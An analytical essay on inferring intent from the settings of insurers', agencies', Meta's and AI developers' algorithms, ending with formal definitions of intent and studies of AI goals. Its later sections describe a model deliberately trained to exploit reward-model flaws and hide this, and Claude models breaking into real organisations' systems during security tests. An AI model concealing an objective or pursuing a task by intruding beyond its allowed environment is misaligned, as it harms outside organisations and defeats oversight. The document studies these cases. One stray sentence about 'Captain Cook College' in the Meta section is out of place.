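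Another reported document bears more directly on purpose. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the nervous system to the list. It estimated that with this change it would turn down about 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid and save about $2.4 million, and that only 5 percent of patients would appeal. The average claim was about $135, so few people would have thought it worth appealing.

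Any competent planner would estimate how many patients would appeal, and if all the denials were correct, Cigna would still save money even if everyone appealed. The estimate is evidence of purpose only if Cigna expected many of the appeals to succeed and still counted the unchallenged denials as savings. An investigator would therefore want to know how often patients won their appeals and whether Cigna used those results to correct the list.

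Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of their case continue, which means their allegations could support a claim if they prove them. The judge did not decide whether Cigna broke the law.

### UnitedHealth's target for matching a prediction

A case against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, concerns a target set for staff at its subsidiary naviHealth. naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long an older patient would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the medical news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the program's prediction, after an earlier target of 3 percent, and that employees who missed the target risked discipline. UnitedHealth says the program only helps to plan care and does not decide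 what the company pays for.

For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours, and one extra day would be 5 percent. If STAT's account is right, a case manager could meet the target only by following the predictions almost exactly or by offsetting each longer stay with a shorter one. Either way, staff would have little room for the individual judgment that UnitedHealth says they exercise.

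A target like this also makes the evidence about the program unreliable. If staff stop payment on the predicted date and the patient goes home because the money has run out, the records will show an accurate prediction. UnitedHealth could then cite the match as proof that the program works.

The company could say that it wanted consistent decisions, and that needlessly long stays are bad for patients as well as expensive. Its treatment of early discharges would help test that explanation. A manager who wants accuracy should worry equally about patients who leave five days early and patients who stay five days late, while a manager who wants to save money will ask only about the late ones. Either manager might have ordered the tightening from 3 percent to 1 percent, so it doesn't show which motive the company had.

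The families who sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 allege that nH Predict has an error rate of 90 percent, based on the share of denials that were reversed on appeal. They also say that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. On those figures, 20 out of 10,000 patients would appeal and 18 would win. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't show that 90 percent of all the denials were wrong. More reliable figures come from a US Senate subcommittee, which reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. The timing is consistent with the families' account but doesn't show how much of the rise was due to the program.

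In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let those based on the insurance contract go ahead. The families argue that UnitedHealth used software to make decisions it had promised clinical staff would make. As with Cigna, they can win that argument without proving that anyone wanted patients to go without care.

### The tool that could no longer recommend release

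When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone it may deport, it uses a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to score how likely the person is to flee or endanger the public. The program could originally recommend detention or release. ICE removed the program's ability to recommend release on bail in 2015, and its ability to recommend any release in 2017. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) cites a study that estimated the change had cut releases by half.

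A harsh risk threshold still allows a program to recommend release for some people, so whoever set it can say that it was meant to separate dangerous people from harmless ones. After ICE removed the option to recommend release, its program still calculated a risk score, but no score, however low, could lead to that recommendation. Concern about risk can't explain that design. The best explanation is that somebody had decided against recommending release before any officer opened a file.

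ICE said that its officers could override the program. But according to figures in *Velesaca v. Decker*, a class action in New York, ICE's New York office released about 47 percent of the people it rated low-risk between 2013 and June 2017, and only about 3 percent between then and September 2019. If ICE had removed the release option so that officers would think for themselves, they would probably have kept releasing many low-risk people. In a preliminary order in March 2020, before any trial, the judge found that the detainees were likely to prove that the office had an unlawful policy of refusing release, and required it to consider each person individually.

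The software probably didn't cause the whole drop, because the president had ordered ICE in January 2017 to detain more people. But that order strengthens the inference about purpose, because detention was a result the government openly wanted rather than an error it tolerated in pursuit of something else. In the other four cases, by contrast, the operators could say that they were aiming at correct decisions and missed.

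Talbert points out that if the software doesn't offer an option, the individual file won't show that an official considered and rejected it, and a judge reading that file has no reason to ask about it. The evidence is in the program's version history, so a detainee's lawyer needs to request the old menu as well as the client's record.

### Reading a series of changes

A version history can also help test the usual excuses, because each one implies something about what the operator will do next. If an insurer says it cut its reviews to 30 seconds because a storm created a backlog of thousands of claims, the reviews should get longer once claims return to normal. If they stay at 30 seconds for three years, the backlog no longer explains them.

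An operator who only wants to save money should accept a cheap way of reducing errors. Human Services could have used payslips to check a few hundred debts calculated by income averaging, and learned within weeks how many were false, at a trivial cost compared with the expected savings. Refusing to do this after the complaints of 2016 would suggest that somebody preferred not to know the error rate, whereas not thinking of it would be incompetence.

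Incompetence is harder to test because it can produce almost any kind of mistake. If incompetence is the cause, some mistakes should hurt the organisation as well as its customers. Robodebt's errors mostly favoured the government, but the arithmetic of averaging would have produced that pattern whatever anyone wanted. The organisation's response after someone explains the mistake is better evidence. The department revised Robodebt several times, and Services Australia, its successor, lists versions called Online Compliance Intervention, Employment Income Confirmation, and Check and Update Past Income. These revisions show that the department could change the process, so its failure to remove the averaging is better evidence of a choice than it would be in an agency that never changed its software.

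Even then, the choice may rest on an honest mistake about the law, like the one the anti-corruption investigators accepted that Withnell's colleagues had made. The Ombudsman's favourable report in 2017 would have reassured any official who didn't know that Wilson had misled the Ombudsman. An investigator therefore has to find out who received each warning and what else that person had been told, which a date on a change log doesn't show.

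The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies document the assumptions and data sources behind the savings they expect from such schemes. The most revealing assumption would often be the number of people expected not to reply or appeal. If an agency has written down that number, an investigator can ask whether the agency checked any of those people's debts before counting the money as saved.

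## Reading the aims of AI developers from their settings

Investigators had to reconstruct much of what Robodebt's planners assumed, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, wrote down many of its assumptions. Meta both builds and runs the AI that screens its advertisers, so it alone chose the settings. Reuters described internal documents about these settings in November and December 2025, in articles reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

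### Meta's 95 percent threshold

Meta's software estimates the chance that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if that estimate was at least 95 percent. Under the cost formula, a company choosing between banning an advertiser and doing nothing would pick that threshold if it considered a wrongful ban 19 times as bad as a missed fraud.

But in 2024 Meta added a third option. It began charging suspected fraudsters below the threshold more to win an ad auction, a surcharge it called a "penalty bid". The threshold therefore separates bans from surcharges, and the 19 to 1 ratio compares the extra harm a ban does to an honest advertiser, relative to a surcharge, with the harm a fraudster still does after paying more. If the surcharge prevented half the harm of a fraud, Meta was treating a wrongful ban as about 9.5 times as bad as a fraud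 it did nothing about. A company worried about ruining small businesses by mistake might defend that ratio.

With the surcharge, Meta earned more from each scam ad it still sold. But Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests, scam reports fell and ad revenue dropped slightly. If that is right, Meta probably didn't adopt the surcharge to profit from fraud.

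### What the revenue cap adds

In the first half of 2025, according to the documents, Meta barred the team vetting suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15 percent of the company's revenue, or about $135 million. Concern for honest advertisers can't explain this cap, though it could explain the threshold. A company with that concern would limit how many honest advertisers it banned, as the insurer did when it capped wrongly frozen claims at 1 percent. Meta's cap counted revenue lost from scam ads the same as revenue lost from ads blocked by mistake.

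Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from ads with clear signs of fraud. The team would have reached the cap after blocking ads worth about 4 percent of that, if it made no mistakes and nobody else bought the empty ad space. But other advertisers would have bought much of the space, so the cap allowed the team to block more than 4 percent.

Stone said the 0.15 percent came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's other plans partly support this. The company aimed to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1 to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025, a reduction almost 19 times as large as the cap. But the manager in charge told staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails." A court could test Stone's account by checking whether the team ever dropped an effective measure because it would have cost too much.

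To the extent that the cap was binding, scam ads were a means to an end for Meta, because it couldn't keep this revenue without running them, though it would presumably have been just as happy to earn the same money from honest advertisers. The victims' losses were less directly connected to that end, because Meta gets paid whether or not anyone falls for an ad. There is strong evidence that Meta knew of those losses and accepted them. According to a document from November 2024, revenue from the legally riskiest scam ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators.

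The best evidence of purpose may be a change in enforcement. In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut banned ads from 19 to 9 percent of the company's Chinese ad revenue. After what a document called a "follow-up from Zuck" (chief executive Mark Zuckerberg), Meta asked the team to pause and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 percent. Captain Cook College also removed a safeguard that worked. Stone replied that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Reuters could not establish exactly what Zuckerberg did, which a court would need to know.

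Courts have mostly sided with Meta so far in the lawsuits over scam ads, but no trial has examined these settings. In June 2026 a judge dismissed a class action because federal securities law barred the state claims, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*. MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026) reports that another suit failed the same month. Other suits continue. In one, Meta argues that it never promised the "impossible task" of shielding users from all misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). No threshold could block all such content, but that doesn't explain why Meta would limit the cost of trying.

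### Strike limits

Reuters also reported that Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes and keep their accounts. The difference could be innocent, because an advertiser that runs 60 times as many ads will attract about 60 times as many mistaken flags. An investigator should therefore compare strikes per ad. If the big spenders also had far more strikes per ad, their spending is the most likely reason Meta let them keep their accounts.

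The risk of mistaken strikes can't easily explain another of Meta's limits. Instagram's former safety chief, Vaishnavi Jayakumar, testified that an account could commit 16 violations involving prostitution and sexual solicitation before being suspended on the 17th, according to The Daily Beast's *Lawsuit Alleges Meta 'Lied To Congress' About Harms To Kids*. Even if half of all strikes were wrong, the chance of 17 independent mistakes in a row would be about 1 in 131,000. The software might keep wrongly flagging the same lawful account, but human review could fix that long before the 17th strike.

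The rule does not suggest that Instagram wanted trafficking on its service. Its managers may have treated solicitation as a minor offence, or never revisited an old number. *Unsealed court documents show Meta turned a blind eye to sex trafficking* (Independent on Saturday, 2025) reports that the plaintiffs allege Meta and other companies were "recklessly ignoring" harm to children, and this evidence fits recklessness better than purpose.

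### Engagement targets in court

Courts have looked much more closely at settings meant to keep people using a product.

| Case | Settings or design in evidence | Mental state | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K.G.M. v. Meta* | Endless scrolling, autoplay, goals for time spent | Jury found negligence, and "malice, oppression or fraud" | $6 million verdict in March 2026; Meta is appealing |
| *New Mexico v. Meta* | Design choices and public statements about safety | Jury found wilful violations | Judgments of $942 million; Meta has said it will appeal the jury's part |
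| State attorneys general v. Meta | Optional time limits, beauty filters, multiple accounts | Judge found enough evidence of intent for a trial | Settled in August 2026, subject to court approval |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Rules for conversations about suicide; automatic risk scores | Family alleges intentional misconduct | No reported verdict |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | Flattery and human-like emotion in some models | States mainly allege deception | Filed in October 2026 |

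K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. AEI, in an article critical of the verdict, notes that the companies could be liable only for harm caused by the design or operation of their platforms. The jury saw a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg aimed to increase time spent by 12 percent the next year, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). A 2022 document set "milestones" for average daily use of Instagram to rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026, KQ2 reports. Zuckerberg said Meta no longer had time goals and told the court he was not trying to "maximize time spent", according to Quartz.

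A milestone can be a forecast or an output target, just as Meta's revenue cap could be a projection or a limit. Whatever managers call it, the milestone is a target if they respond to a low number by ordering changes to the app until use rises again, and a forecast if they only note the miss and move on.

Even a real target for time spent doesn't prove that Meta wanted addiction, because an hour that a teenager enjoys counts the same as an hour she wishes she had spent asleep. Meta's own research also gave it a reason to avoid compulsive use. Teenagers who said Instagram was interfering with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete it, according to a document cited in *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). But in another document cited in the order, someone wrote that teenagers are sensitive to the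 "feel good effects of dopamine" and that this "presents opportunities for us". The writer was at least thinking about using a weakness as a means.

The Los Angeles jury didn't have to decide between those readings. Under California law, malice means either intent to injure or despicable conduct with a willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. MLex reports that the jury found malice, oppression or fraud, any one of which is enough for punitive damages. A press release carried by National Law Review as *Jury Orders $3 Million in Punitive Damages Against Meta and YouTube* changed the "or" to "and", which makes the finding sound broader than it needed to be. The trial judge relied on conscious disregard when she upheld the punitive award in June, according to a passage quoted in Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M.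 Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, and ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that YouTube plans to do the same. Jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial, against Meta and Snap, began in late October.

In the states' case, the most interesting settings were tools for limiting use, such as "Take a Break". An internal document suggested that these tools "served as proof points but weren't effective at reducing behaviors". A company may launch a weak safeguard in good faith, but if it keeps advertising the safeguard after learning that it doesn't work, the safeguard becomes evidence against the company. The judge found enough evidence of intent to meet the highest standard in any of the states' laws, but at that stage she had to read the evidence in the states' favour.

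The trial began on 18 August, and Meta settled eight days later, so nobody will rule on what Meta intended in that case. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states and several other jurisdictions, and Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

### ChatGPT's rules on suicide

Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued its developer, OpenAI, in San Francisco that August. They allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and that OpenAI never ended a conversation or alerted anyone.

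If that is right, OpenAI had a score but no threshold for intervening. This has the same effect as setting the threshold above every possible score, as with the insurer that freezes no claims. The scores are good evidence of what OpenAI could have known about Adam, but they don't prove that any employee knew it, since software can flag a message that nobody reads. They are stronger evidence that a safer design was available.

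In October 2025 the family amended the complaint, changing the allegation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. The family now alleges that OpenAI's guidelines once required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, that OpenAI replaced this in May 2024 with an instruction to keep the conversation going, and that it relaxed the rules again in February 2025.

The first of these changes has a plausible innocent purpose. A person in despair may feel abandoned if a chatbot refuses to talk, and may accept help from one that keeps responding. The family would need to show why OpenAI made the change, for example with a memo in which staff complained that refusals reduced use. Even that would prove only that OpenAI wanted users to keep talking. Nothing in the allegations suggests that Adam's death served any aim of the company, so "intentional" here must refer to the decision to weaken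 the rules. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that Adam misused the product and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Many similar suits have followed, and California has consolidated some of them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the complaints that eight state attorneys general filed in October. The states say that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and they cite its models' flattery of users as evidence that it was trying to build dependency. Like time spent, this evidence is ambiguous, because people also return to a chatbot that is useful. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), several families who sued the same week pleaded negligence, which does not require them to prove what OpenAI wanted.

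### Risk thresholds in safety frameworks

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish frameworks for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. Most thresholds in these frameworks describe what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, requires stronger safeguards once a model could meaningfully help novices make known biological or chemical weapons. Nobody can tell from such a threshold how much harm the company would accept.

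xAI's *Risk Management Framework* gave numbers. Under the August 2025 version, xAI would release a model if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on subjects such as biological weapons. For loss of control, the model had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts its own beliefs.

On a favourable reading, these numbers show care. xAI measured a danger, chose a limit and told the public, while a developer with no stated limit might release something worse. A tolerance can also look like indifference only because it is out of context. In 2023, Meta's safety staff hoped to dismiss no more than 75 percent of valid user reports of scams, which would have been an improvement because Meta had been ignoring or wrongly rejecting 96 percent.

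On a hostile reading, xAI's limit is a written acceptance that its model will answer some restricted questions. If each restricted question has a 1 in 20 chance of being answered, someone who asks 20 of them will get at least one answer about 64 percent of the time. Across millions of users, xAI could be practically certain that a model at the limit would answer some questions it shouldn't.

Both readings are right about part of the evidence. The number can prove that the developer knew some dangerous answers would get through, but not that it knew anyone would use them to build a weapon, since building one also takes materials and skill. If there were an attack, a prosecutor could usually argue at most recklessness, or dolus eventualis in a country that recognises it. The developer would reply that it trusted other barriers, such as checks on people who order dangerous materials. Its tests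 of those barriers would then matter more than the 1 in 20 figure.

A developer's actions near its limit also reveal its aims. Suppose a new model answers 1 in 10 restricted questions a week before its launch. A developer that delays the launch to fix the filter is treating the limit as a safety rule, while one that raises the limit to 1 in 8 that week has shown that the launch date mattered more. OpenAI's framework openly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though the company promises to announce the change and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Using such a clause would show that a developer's tolerance depends partly on its rivals, but it would not be evidence that the developer wanted anyone to come to harm.

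### Using published thresholds as evidence

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and describe the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. American courts generally let a claimant use a company's own statements against it, so these documents should be usable as evidence of what a developer knew. But the law doesn't require developers to say how much risk they accept, and many will probably describe their thresholds only in words.

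SB 53 may be more useful for tracing changes. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Investigators can then compare the dated change and the stated reason with internal messages from the same month. If the developer publicly cited new research but its staff discussed only a launch date, the mismatch is evidence that someone was hiding the real reason.

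The law also sets a penalty of up to $1 million for each time a developer violates its own framework, though only the state attorney general can bring that case. A breach is easier to prove when the framework sets a precise limit than when it promises to keep risk "acceptable", so lawyers have a reason to remove the numbers before publication. A claimant should therefore ask for the test results and drafts as well as the published framework.

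### Liability for unintended actions

Congress may let some claimants avoid the question of intent. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If an AI agent told to tidy up a customer's files broke into another company's server, the victim would not have to show that the developer intended the break-in. Lack of intent would be the developer's best defence to an ordinary claim of intentional wrongdoing, but it would not help here because the draft covers unintended actions.

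Models have already acted beyond their instructions in ways that affected outsiders, so the problem is practical. But the word "unintended" would create new disputes. A developer might argue that somebody did intend the break-in, because the user asked for it or the operator allowed it. The parties would still examine settings, but mainly to find out what the model was permitted to do. The Act is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

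### When the operator can change the setting

Meta runs the advertising system it built, but AI developers often sell access to a model that other companies then adjust. Suppose a developer supplies a chatbot with a strict self-harm filter, and the operator of a companionship app loosens the filter because its warnings interrupt conversations. That change is evidence of what the operator wanted but reveals little about the developer, which may have made the filter adjustable so that a crisis charity could talk more frankly with its clients.

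The developer still chose the default and how far operators could depart from it. It may also have usage data that no operator sees. If those data show that most companionship apps loosen the filter, and that their users then raise the subject of suicide more often without getting help, the developer knows about the problem and could set a minimum filter level for such apps. Terms of service that forbid dangerous uses would help its case less than such a minimum, as with the instructions in Tesla's manual.

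As with Workday's customers, an operator that keeps the default setting may know nothing about its effects. A test report that only the developer had is evidence only of what the developer knew.

Meta's settlement with the states shows why it matters who controls a setting. Teenagers could ignore the earlier "Take a Break" tool, so Meta could attribute a teenager's four hours on Instagram at night to her own choice. Meta (2026) says that teenagers won't be able to turn off the new daily limits, and the California Attorney General says that only a parent can lift the overnight block under the agreement. If a teenager is still scrolling at three in the morning, either a parent will have lifted the block or Meta will have to explain why it didn't work.

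## Inferring the goals of AI systems from training settings and behaviour

Meta's staff chose the percentage at which their software banned an advertiser, and the software applied it. The developer of a large AI model has less direct control. It chooses what to reward during training, then has to find out what the model has learned. Training settings are therefore good evidence of what the developer wanted but weaker evidence of what the model is pursuing, if it is pursuing anything.

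### Two ways a reward can mislead

Training scores a model's behaviour with a reward function and adjusts the model to score higher. Developers have to reward something they can measure, which may not be quite what they want. Researchers call it reward misspecification when a model can score well by doing something its developer would object to.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that recommends videos. Each user prefers either comedy or drama, and will watch any video that matches that preference or is addictive. The system gets a reward of 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise, so it can get the maximum reward either by learning what each user prefers or by showing everyone addictive videos. The reward is good evidence that the developer wanted people to watch, but it doesn't show whether the developer had thought about addiction or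 which strategy the system learned.

A model can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward if another goal earned the same reward during training. This is called goal misgeneralisation. The standard example is from 2022, when Lauro Langosco and colleagues studied an AI agent that had learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and carried on to the end. Agents trained with coins in varied places went for the coin.

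An investigator who looked only at the first agent's reward function would conclude that its goal was to collect coins. The developers also chose where the coins were during training, and that was the setting that mattered. A developer that released a model knowing its training situations were too narrow may have been reckless, but the model's behaviour wouldn't show that the developer wanted the result.

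### Telling a side effect from a means

Several researchers have tried to define intention precisely enough to test a machine for it. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that, roughly, an agent intends a result if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that result. To apply this, we need to know which actions were available, what the agent expected each to cause, and its utility function, which scores every possible outcome.

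Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent that can freeze or release a batch of two claims. Investigating a frozen batch costs $100, and the agent's utility is the money it saves the insurer. In the first case, one claim is a $900 fraud and the other is honest, so freezing the batch stops the fraud but makes the honest claimant wait. In the second case, both claims are honest, but one claimant will give up a $900 claim if she has to wait.

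| Case | Result guaranteed whatever the agent does | Utility of freezing | Utility of releasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fraud | None | 800 | 0 |
| One fraud | The fraud is stopped | 800 | 900 |
| One fraud | The honest claimant waits | 800 | 0 |
| No fraud | None | 800 | 0 |
| No fraud | The claimant waits | 800 | 900 |

In the first case, the agent would release the batch if the fraud were certain to fail anyway, so it intends to stop the fraud. It would still freeze the batch if the honest claimant had to wait anyway, so her delay is a side effect. In the second case, the agent would have no reason to freeze anything if the claimant had to wait anyway, because she would give up without the insurer having to spend $100. The agent therefore intends her delay as a means, even though its utility function doesn't include delay.

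The definition needs refining for agents with more than one reason to act. Suppose freezing saved $900 from a fraud and $900 from someone giving up, for a utility of 1,700. Guaranteeing only one of these results would raise the utility of releasing to 900, still less than freezing, so the agent would seem to intend neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of results that would change the decision if guaranteed together. Guaranteeing both would raise the utility of releasing to 1,800, more than freezing, so the agent intends both.

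Which results count as intended also depends on the alternatives we compare. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative was not working, but only to impress his girlfriend if the alternative was a job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents. Opposing lawyers could exploit this by choosing different comparisons for the same conduct.

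### Ashton's three kinds of intent

Ashton draws on criminal law to define intent for algorithms. Under this definition, an algorithm directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed to cause it. The aim can be explicit, or implicit if the algorithm had another action available that it expected to be less likely to cause the result.

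That last clause is too broad. The claims agent could have released the batch, which would have made the honest claimant less likely to wait, so the clause would count her delay as directly intended even in the first case. It would also count the deaths of the plane owner's passengers as directly intended, although Ashton uses them as an example of oblique intent. Ashton points out that courts treat avoidable harm as evidence of purpose, but including avoidability in the definition erases the difference between a means and a side effect.

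The definition of oblique intent adapts the Law Commission's proposal on almost certain side effects. It is easier to apply because nobody has to work out the algorithm's whole utility function, and investigators may be able to read its probability estimates directly, which they can't do with a person. In a formal version, Ashton represents "almost certain" by a number between 0 and 1, so the test for intent has its own threshold, which somebody has to choose.

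Ulterior intent concerns future conduct. An algorithm has it if it is already committed to an action in a situation that may arise later, and would intend the result then. A person can change her mind before then, but a program with fixed rules can't. Ashton notes the awkward consequence that a program could have a criminal intent from the day of its release because of a situation that never arises.

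Some systems don't fit these definitions well. Ashton notes that certain reinforcement-learning programs have mastered games without explicitly predicting what their actions will cause. They learn which moves tend to lead to reward, so an investigator may not find a foreseen result inside them.

### Changing the situation and watching the response

The claims agent was easy to analyse because its utility function was given. An investigator who used a real model's training reward as its utility function would be assuming that the model had learned the intended goal, which is what the investigator is trying to find out.

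Ward and colleagues avoid this by defining intention through behaviour as well. A system intended a result if it changes what it does when researchers guarantee that result. The first CoinRun agent fails this test for the coin, because it kept running to the end of the level even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it. Agents trained with varied coin positions pass. Ward and colleagues prove that the test matches a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and utility, but only if the agent makes the best choice in every altered situation and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

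The researchers also tried the test on GPT-4, an older language model. They asked whether someone having a heart attack should chew aspirin, and its answer was to call for emergency help. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, its answer was to take the aspirin. This is some evidence that the first answer was meant to get the user to call for help.

Another result shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once they claimed to know. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, or the added sentence may have led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful.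 Researchers often guarantee a result for a language model by adding words to the prompt, and those words can have other effects.

### Measuring goal-directedness

A system may also pursue a goal weakly or inconsistently. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system on how much better we can predict its behaviour by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random.

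Their simplest example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best prediction that treats cheese as its goal but allows for mistakes gives its moves an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves, and one that moves at random scores zero.

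A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable. The measure therefore shows that the mouse's behaviour is strongly connected to the cheese, but not whether the mouse seeks or avoids it. MacDermott and colleagues say that adding a plus or minus sign could distinguish the two.

The choice of what to measure is a bigger problem. If we take a system's own actions as the goal, any system that always gives the same response to the same input gets the maximum score, so measuring how far a chatbot aims at the text it writes would be pointless. A system might also get a low score while aiming strongly at something nobody thought to measure. An easy goal lowers the score too. When the researchers enlarged the target area in a small simulated world, a policy that was still perfect scored lower, because reaching the target had become weaker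 evidence that the policy was aiming for it. Calculating the score also requires running different policies in the system's environment, which may take too much computing power for large systems.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and all of these could produce the same run. A high score on a measure of goal-directedness shows only that a formal model fits the system well.

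A score does depend on how we describe the goal, but some descriptions predict behaviour better than others. We can test them by replacing the cheese with bread and seeing whether the mouse still runs. No experiment will settle every possible description, but an investigator seldom needs that. It would help a great deal just to know whether the insurer's agent still freezes claims when there is no fraud to stop.

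### Looking inside the model

Behaviour alone can't always distinguish a system with a different goal from one that is bad at its task. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore combined behavioural tests with a look inside the model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square on a grid, one move at a time.

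The AI system made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls, which suggests limited ability. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. The system was good at intermediate steps, always fetching a key when it needed one to open a door.

Then the researchers left the key on the grid but removed the door. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key about two-thirds of the time. It may have learned from its training text that keys in games are worth having. A useful follow-up would be to give the model a key at the start. If it still went after a second one, it probably wasn't collecting keys just to be ready for a door.

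Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs called probes to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Such a map could help distinguish a mistake from a different aim. If a model moves to the wrong square and its internal map places the goal there, it has probably mistaken the goal's location. But a probe finds only what researchers train it to look for, and information can be present in a model without affecting what it does.

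*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and their collaborators, tested more directly whether investigators can find a hidden goal. The researchers deliberately trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first gave it invented documents describing what such programs supposedly overrate, such as recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to avoid admitting this. It also exploited flaws from the documents that this later training had never covered, so it seemed to have learned something more general than a list of tricks.

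Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model, without knowing what its training had been designed to produce. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They searched the data, examined the model's internal activity and tried to get it to reveal the objective in conversation. The fourth team could only send the model messages, as an ordinary customer would, and failed to find the objective.

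The extra access probably made the difference, but the comparison doesn't prove it because only one team was in the restricted group. The training data described the flaws that the model exploited, so a team that found the right documents had a strong clue. A goal that developed by accident might leave nothing so explicit. The researchers had also planted the goal, so they knew the right answer, whereas investigators of a real incident would have no known answer to check theirs against. Still, the study gives courts and regulators a good reason to ask for the training data and the model's weights as well as its chat logs.

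### Claude's intrusions during security tests

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The tests asked a model to break into another machine on a network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. TechSpot reports that the incidents involved six runs, and that Anthropic blamed a "failure of operational security" but conceded that its models were not "perfectly aligned".

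Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That figure would be reassuring if the models had come across real companies' systems in most of the other runs and left them alone, but it is weak evidence of their restraint if they rarely came across any.

In September Anthropic published an assessment that also covered a fourth incident. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

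Breaking into a machine was clearly a means of getting the flag, so the models intended it under any of the formal definitions. It is less clear that they intended to break into a real company. Ward and colleagues discuss a man who is on his way to kill his uncle when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He didn't intend that death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Similarly, a model that believed a company's server was part of the exercise would not have intended to break into a real company, and would be mistaken rather than reckless.

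Researchers could test these explanations by repeating the exercise in a sealed environment with a few changes.

| Change to the test | If the model was mistaken | If it was reckless | If it wanted access to real systems |
|---|---|---|---|
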